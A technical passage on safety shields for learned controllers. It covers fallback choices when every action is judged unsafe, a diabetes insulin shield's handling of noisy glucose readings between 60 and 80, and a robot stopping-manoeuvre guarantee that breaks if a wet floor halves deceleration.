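A layer also needs a fallback for when every action looks unsafe. The adaptive shield takes the action with the highest score, and the hard version of the Latent Q-Barrier shield takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. Both fallbacks rely on the same predictions the layer used to judge every action unsafe. The proof for adaptive shielding accounts for such steps through $\bar\epsilon$, counting each as a possible violation.

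The diabetes shield stops using forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small amounts of noise in that range made it repeatedly recommend emergency carbohydrates. It then relies mainly on the policy, which may not have been trained on patients like the current one. Two simple rules limit the danger. The simulator rejects insulin doses when glucose is below 70, and the shield strongly favours emergency carbohydrates and penalises insulin when it is below 60. The fixed-rule shield's poor results show why such rules need separate testing, since a rule that prevents one kind of harm can cause another.

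Cinun and Hu give the most complete answer, because their layer checks the fallback before the robot needs it. The stopping manoeuvre must avoid every detected obstacle and end in a state where the robot can safely remain. Their proof assumes continuous control and a correct model of motion. If a wet floor halved the robot's deceleration, the stopping distance in the earlier example would double from 0.4 to 0.8 metres, and the layer would approve commands that left the robot unable to stop in time.
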